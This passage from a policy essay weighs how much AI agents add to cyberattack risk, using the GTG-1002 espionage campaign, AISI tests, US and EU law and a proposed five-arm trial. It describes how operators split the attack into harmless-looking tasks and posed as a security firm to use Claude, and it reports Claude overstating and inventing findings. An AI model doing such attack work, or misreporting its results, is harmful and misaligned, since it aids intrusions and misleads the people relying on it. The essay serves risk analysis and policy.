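| Moving through the network | Most of it | Approved the use of stolen logins |
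| Collecting data | Gathered it and sorted it by value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | All of it | – |

If people's time is what limits a group, and AI takes over a share a of the hours, the same people can run up to

1 / (1 − a)

times as many operations. A share of 80% makes that five times as many, and a share of 90% makes it ten. The multiplier is thus very sensitive to a figure that Anthropic gives only as a range. Any extra work that AI creates also lowers it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it claimed. If checking took another 10% of the original hours, the 90% case would fall from ten times as many operations to five.

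Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned the 80% to 90% figure when it came out, and there are good reasons for caution. Anthropic doesn't say what unit it used to measure the work. In one of its two worked examples, Claude ran for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude ran for two to six hours while a person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did about 3% to 5% of the work in these examples, much less than the 10% to 20% Anthropic gives for the campaign, so the overall figure must include something else or use another measure.

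Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. If the operators studied their targets elsewhere, wrote their own software or spent days checking results, Anthropic would see little of that, and the AI's share of the work would look too large. The report contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let another security team check the account.

Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since its report ends by recommending AI to defenders. But a company gains little from announcing that spies used its product, so Anthropic's commercial interests are mixed.

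The larger difficulty is that nobody observed the same group without AI. It might have attacked the same 30 organisations with more staff, attacked only five of them, or used another company's model. Anthropic calls the group well resourced and professionally coordinated, which suggests that it already had people who could break into networks. The right baseline for such a group is its own staff, and estimating uplift would require knowing how many break-ins they managed per month before they used Claude. The case therefore shows that an agent can do most of the hands-on work of real espionage, but not how much more espionage took place as a result.

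The attack also doesn't support Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. A professional group chose the targets, built the surrounding software and caught the model's mistakes. A beginner might not do any of these well.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that in an AI-assisted attack the harmful combination exists only in the attacker's own code. Their argument partly holds for GTG-1002. Its operators posed as a legitimate security firm and had software divide each attack into tasks that looked harmless separately, so the malicious purpose lay mostly outside the model. *Script Kiddie Uplift* similarly found that models rarely refused when people asked for help one step at a time, even when the same models recognised the danger in a separate test. But Claude also made decisions about how to carry out the attacks, which a search engine does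 not do. It found weaknesses, worked out which stolen logins opened which systems, and judged which data was valuable.

### What attackers could already use or buy

Sceptics can find support in Anthropic's own account. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional testers use, and its custom software mainly connected those tools to Claude. A year earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had counted such tools as part of the existing risk. Attackers who can't use the tools can pay someone who can. Criminal groups have rented out ransomware for years, usually for a share of the ransom, and others sell stolen logins. On this view, an agent replaces services that were already on sale, and the added risk may be small.

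Attackers also still get in mostly through old routes. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, which covers the annual report of the UK government's cyber defence body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections for the gaps that AI now exposes. Better maintenance would therefore stop many attacks whether or not AI carried them out.

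This is a strong argument about where to spend money on defence, but weaker evidence that AI adds little, because an old weakness does no harm until somebody exploits it. Suppose 1,000 organisations have such a weakness, half of all attempts to exploit it succeed, and criminals have enough staff for 50 attempts a month. They achieve 25 break-ins. If agents let them make 500 attempts, they achieve 250, with the same weaknesses, tools and success rate. In its report, the NCSC does say that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale".

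AISI's results also suggest that the tools aren't enough without a capable operator. In The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 had standard security tools and finished none of its ten attempts, while the newer Mythos finished six, so the gain came from the model. On Zero Energy, the Astra models also built or repaired tools, so some of what they used couldn't be downloaded. A skilled person with the same tools would be a fairer baseline, but AISI hasn't reported results for one.

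Criminal services may make agents more dangerous. AISI points out that an attacker with such a model would still need a way into the network, and its simulations start the agent at a point that a real attacker would have to reach first. Sellers of stolen logins offer that access. A novice who could do nothing with a purchased login two years ago might now hand it to an agent. If this happens often, an analyst who subtracts the criminal market from the total risk will understate what AI adds, because the market and the agent create more risk together than the sum of what each creates alone.

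The strongest reply is that real organisations defend themselves against attacks. Zero Energy had nobody watching for intruders, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, because the NCSC often finds poor security.

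For now, safeguards and restricted access keep most criminals from using a model like Astra. Haigh cited AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and expects open models with comparable cyber abilities during 2027. Once that happens, a baseline of existing attack tools will have to include free AI agents.

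## Which baseline fits which decision, in law and in release policy

Whether free AI agents belong in the baseline is partly a legal question, because lawmakers have written their own comparisons into the rules for advanced AI. One is in California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The law covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### California's exclusion for public information

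According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an online archive, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
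- acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from "information that a frontier model outputs" if that information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". So a developer doesn't have to count the risk from a chatbot that repeats what is in a textbook.

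The last few words matter most because the law defines a foundation model as any model, however small, that is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. Information that people can get only from a free chatbot therefore doesn't count as public, and a company can't excuse its new model by pointing to a rival's open-weight one. In effect, this is a pre-AI baseline with no fixed year. It is easier to apply than OpenAI's 2021 baseline because the developer only has to find the information in a book, a paper or a website, instead of reconstructing the internet as it was that year.

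Websites will become a harder case as AI writes more of them. If a chatbot wrote a page, one could argue that the source is a foundation model and the exclusion doesn't apply. Developers who want to avoid this argument will cite pages published before ChatGPT's release.

The phrase "substantially similar form" matters when a model combines facts from many sources. The facts in a finished plan may be spread over forty papers, and it is doubtful that the papers and the plan present them in a similar form. A developer would argue that every fact was public, while the state would argue that the model did the difficult part by putting the facts together. The wording seems to favour the state, but it doesn't settle how much assembly is enough to make the form substantially different.

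### Code and actions

A script that a user requests and then runs is probably information under this law, since it is text the model outputs. The exclusion applies if a nearly identical script is on a public website, but if the model wrote the script for one particular network, nothing similar is public and the risk counts.

If the model runs the script itself, the exclusion probably doesn't apply. SB 53 defines an AI model as a system whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", so "outputs" means more than text, and the exclusion covers only outputs that are information. The clause on unsupervised conduct also doesn't mention what is public. The damage would come from the agent carrying out the break-in, even if, as a developer might argue, every command it typed appears in some public manual. The law doesn't define "information", so a court may have to decide.

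The conduct clause leaves a larger gap because it applies only where there is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people approved the main steps. Suppose a group caused a billion dollars of damage in the same way. The developer could argue that the conduct clause didn't apply because people had supervised the agent, and that the assistance clause didn't apply because it covers only the four listed kinds of weapons. The state could answer that a few minutes of approval during several hours of work is not meaningful supervision. The result would depend on how much the people did, so a comparison with search would be irrelevant.

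A separate exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, but only if the model "did not materially contribute". An agent that operates a free hacking toolkit probably does contribute materially, so its developer couldn't claim the exclusion just because the toolkit was free to download.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, with thresholds they choose themselves, and summaries of their risk assessments. It does not stop them from releasing a dangerous model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks those documents must cover and which incidents a developer must report to the state.

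### Other laws and guidelines

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) summarised this as an exception for information already publicly available.

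The exclusions for public information in SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in two ways. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models as public sources, meaning models that cost more than $100 million to train or were expensive adaptations of one. A smaller chatbot would have counted as a public source, so the baseline included some AI. SB 53 rules out foundation models of every size, which makes it stricter on this point, although Center for AI Safety's *California SB 53 Passes the Legislature* calls it the "weaker sequel". But SB 53 also dropped the reference to an "ordinary person", so a paper that only a specialist would find or understand can count as public. That makes the exclusion more generous to developers. The older wording was closer to what an uplift trial measures, because it concerned what a particular kind of person could find.

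SB 1047 also dealt more directly with agents. Its definition of critical harm included $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure from a model "conducting" a cyberattack or giving precise instructions for one, with or without human supervision. The bill counted a copy of a model combined with other software as a version of that model, which would have covered most agents.

New York's version is nearly the same as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the official text, New York State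 Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's exclusion word for word. Readers who rely on summaries may miss how the exclusion works. The law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes it as covering "otherwise publicly available information" but leaves out the condition about foundation models, without which any free chatbot would be part of the baseline.

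The states differ in how they can correct the definition of catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must review three definitions every year, but not this one; the three concern which models and companies the law covers. New York's new oversight office must publish a yearly report from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the law. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. A company could use that right to argue that the attacker would have used a rival's agent anyway.

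The European Union mainly compares models with each other. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet those duties. People who drafted the Code's safety chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the definition centers on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies. The Act also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

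The Code also uses other models as baselines. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, a company can skip independent outside testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions a similar exemption from publishing summaries. This saves testers from examining near-copies, but if companies may compare a model with one that was itself exempt, small increases could accumulate, as they did in the example of five releases. The comparison should always be with a model that outsiders have tested. The standard for methods is also partly relative, since *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

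NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the American standards agency, comes closest to a post-AI baseline. It covers only the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces, and advises developers to compare the model with what attackers already have, including "existing models or other digital tools". It also counts a model as adding new risk if the model makes harmful activity cheaper, more frequent or larger in scale, even if success is no more likely.

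| Text | What it compares a model with | What the comparison decides |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Public information, including from smaller AI models; nothing where the model acts | Which harms could block a release |
| SB 53 | Public information, excluding anything from a foundation model; nothing for unsupervised actions | Which risks developers must assess and report |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
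| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Other models | Which companies have extra duties, and who is exempt from some of them |
| NIST's draft guidance | Existing models and other tools | How large the risk is |

A company that operates in all these places has to combine the comparisons or choose among them. In the framework that OpenAI published to comply with the Californian and European rules, the baseline varies by tier. The lowest cyber tier covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources", but also "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods. Help of the first kind by definition adds nothing beyond what search provides, while help of the second kind could add a lot.

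### One agent, several comparisons

An invented case shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A company wants to know how much its new agent would help a novice take over a small firm's computer network. With the agent, a novice succeeds in 12% of attempts, and each attempt costs $500.

| Without the new agent, the novice uses | Success rate | Uplift from the new agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
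| Tools of 2021 | 2% | +10 points | 6.0 |
| Today's search | 4% | +8 points | 3.0 |
| Best free rival agent | 9% | +3 points | 1.3 |
| Hired specialist, $20,000 per attempt | 15% | −3 points | 0.8 |

Of the 10 points since 2021, changes to search and other public tools account for 2, existing free agents for 5, and the new agent for 3.

The 3-point difference may understate what the release adds, because an attacker can use both agents. Suppose each agent always succeeds or always fails on a given network, as METR found for many software tasks. Rerunning the rival after it fails would then gain nothing, but switching to the new agent might work. If the new agent can take over every network that the rival can, having both raises the success rate from 9% to 12%. If the two agents succeed on entirely different networks, the rate rises to 21%. The release therefore adds between 3 and 12 points,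 and a trial that tests each agent separately can't narrow that range.

The −3 is also misleading because an attacker with $20,000 and one target can still hire the specialist. A novice with $500 could never afford the specialist, so the right comparison for that person is the free rival.

On average, a successful break-in costs about $133,000 with the specialist and about $4,200 with the agent, or about 1/32 as much. An attacker with $20,000 could pay for one attempt by the specialist or 40 by the agent. The 40 attempts, each against a different firm, would produce 4.8 break-ins on average, compared with 0.15 for the specialist's attempt.

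Finally, suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year, each success does $50,000 of damage, and the government has decided to tolerate $5 million of damage a year. The damage would be $1 million with the tools of 2021, $2 million with search and $4.5 million with the free rival. With the new agent it would be $6 million, which is over the limit.

If the possible harm were large enough for the legal texts to apply, they would differ considerably in how they treat this agent. Under SB 53, an attack the agent carried out unsupervised would count in full, with nothing subtracted for search or for the free rival. If the novice supervised the agent closely, the attack might not count at all. A developer following NIST's draft would subtract what attackers could do with the rival. In the EU, much would depend on whether the new agent was as capable as the most advanced models.

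### Matching comparisons to questions

One way to choose among these figures is to start from the decision, because it determines the baseline, which is what would happen otherwise.

| Question | Baseline | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Should the company release this agent? | Best free rival | +3 points, or up to +12 if attackers use both |
| How much stronger must society's defences be? | Tools of 2021 | +10 points, or six times as many successes |
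| What work does the agent replace? | Hired specialist | Slightly less reliable, 32 times cheaper per success |
| Is the total risk tolerable? | None, only a limit | $6 million against $5 million |

A rival system is the right baseline for the release decision only while it is free and will answer dangerous requests. If the company plans to publish its agent's weights, how far the agent is ahead of the rival matters too.

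Hospitals, software suppliers and the police need to know the full rise in successful attempts since they built their defences. If 20 attempts in a thousand succeeded then and 120 succeed now, the rise is 10 percentage points. A minister who planned only for the 3 points would leave out the 7 that had already happened. The 8 points over search are a fairer measure for deciding how much AI companies should pay towards those defences, because they leave out most changes unrelated to AI.

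Comparing AI with a specialist helps police and insurers see which crimes are about to become cheap, but it does little to show whether novices can now do something nobody could do before. The total risk matters most to whoever sets the limit, and it would double if the low price drew in twice as many attackers.

An appendix to NIST's draft offers another reading, which ties what evaluators can conclude to how realistic the test is. If the task closely resembles real misuse, such as finding and exploiting flaws in real software, they may be able to draw conclusions directly from how well the model does. If it is a puzzle, they should use it mainly to compare the model with other models or with people. Whether a baseline is needed then depends on the quality of the evidence. The two approaches can be combined, since an unrealistic test is poor evidence for any of the four questions. But when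 the test is very good, NIST's appendix would allow a direct judgement, while the release question would still require a comparison with the rival.

### Choosing the convenient baseline

One objection to matching baselines to decisions is that it lets each party pick the baseline it likes. The company will report that its agent is less reliable than a specialist, or that it adds 3 points to what is already freely available. A campaigner will report that the agent makes novices six times as likely to succeed. Both are correct, and each can name a question that their figure answers.

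The industry has tried to influence the choice of baseline. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, recommended that NIST's guidance take account of how open a model is, and gave a marginal risk framework as an example. The request is sensible, and NIST's second draft defines its scope as marginal risk. But a baseline that includes existing models also tends to produce the smallest marginal risk figures for the association's members.

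The same baseline produces the least certain figures. With 180 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap between 9% and 12% would run from about −3 to +9 percentage points. A company could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift over existing tools, even if the real gap were as large as the one it would have had to report against search.

A company could limit this by stating before the test which decision it faces and which comparison will settle it, then publishing all the figures, including those it didn't use. California's law already requires large developers to publish their thresholds and, if they materially change their framework, to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Switching the baseline from search to rival models would probably count as a material change. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic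 risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. No one has yet tested whether quoting only the smallest figure counts as misleading.

These rules don't fully remove the objection, because parties who can't choose the baseline can still argue about which question is being decided. The company will call it a release decision, and the regulator will call it a decision about total risk. In the invented case the two approaches give different answers, because an addition of 3 points looks modest but takes the damage over the limit. No comparison can resolve this, so somebody has to decide in advance which figure takes priority. A reasonable rule is to use the release comparison unless the release would take total risk over the limit, in which case the limit decides. This is hard on the company that comes last, so its rivals should arguably share the burden.

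### A trial with several baselines

Measuring every baseline in one trial would make it much harder to pick a convenient one. Researchers could randomly assign novices to five groups and give each group the same tasks and the same amount of time.

| Group | What its members may use |
|---|---|
| 1 | The web, with AI tools and AI answers blocked |
| 2 | The ordinary web, including AI answers in search |
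| 3 | The ordinary web and the best free agent |
| 4 | The same as group 3, plus the new model as a chat assistant that can't act |
| 5 | The same as group 3, plus the new model as a full agent |

Group 5 minus group 3 is what the release adds for people who already have the free agent, including those who switch between the two. Group 5 minus group 1 approximates the effect of AI as a whole, though group 1 is only a rough stand-in for 2021. The gap between groups 1 and 2 shows how much AI has already changed ordinary search. The difference between groups 5 and 4 is the most informative about agents, because both groups use the same model and differ only in whether it can act. If group 4 does nearly as well, most of the danger comes from advice, but if group 5 does much better, trials of chat assistants have left most of the danger unmeasured.

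Two smaller tests would run alongside. In the first, about twenty specialists would do the same tasks without AI, at their normal rates. That is too few to measure their success rate precisely, but enough for a rough estimate of hours and cost. In the second, the new agent and the free rival would each attempt the tasks alone, many times. According to NIST's draft, only tests of a person working with a model are directly meaningful for tasks that don't divide neatly between person and machine. If the agent alone does far better than group 5, the novices are holding it back, and an attacker with a little more skill could get more out of it.

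Every novice would get the same budget, say $2,000, to spend on agent runs or other permitted tools. The organisers could then measure how many attempts people make and how much each success costs, which they can't do in a trial that allows one attempt each. They should also compensate for real attackers having more time than the novices. For red teams, the testers who try to get round a model's safeguards, NIST recommends doing this by giving them extra resources or an easier task.

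The number of people needed in each group depends on how small a difference the study must detect. By the standard formula, about 180 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 12%. Five such groups would need 900 people, almost six times as many as took part in the largest laboratory trial in biology. Detecting the difference between 9% and 12% would take about 1,600 people per group, which is probably not feasible. For that comparison, researchers would have to count the steps each person completes, which requires fewer people, and also use results from agents working alone. At $500 a run, 1,600 runs of the new agent would cost $800,000, perhaps less than recruiting and paying 3,200 people for several weeks.

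Before recruiting anyone, the organisers would publish which gap they will use to answer each question and how large it must be to change the decision. An outside body should hold the data, because the company has an interest in the result. Cyber tasks could run on a closed network with defenders watching. Biology tasks would need harmless substitutes and could take months.

By the time such a trial ended, newer agents would be available. Drug researchers have a partial solution called a platform trial, in which new treatments join a running trial and share its control groups. Groups 1 to 3 could continue while each new model got its own versions of groups 4 and 5, although the free agent in group 3 would need replacing whenever a better one appeared. The organisers would still have to recruit some new people into the first two groups for each new model, because the web and the people who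 search it keep changing. If the new recruits did much better or worse than earlier ones, the organisers would have to discard the old results and compare each model only with people recruited at the same time.
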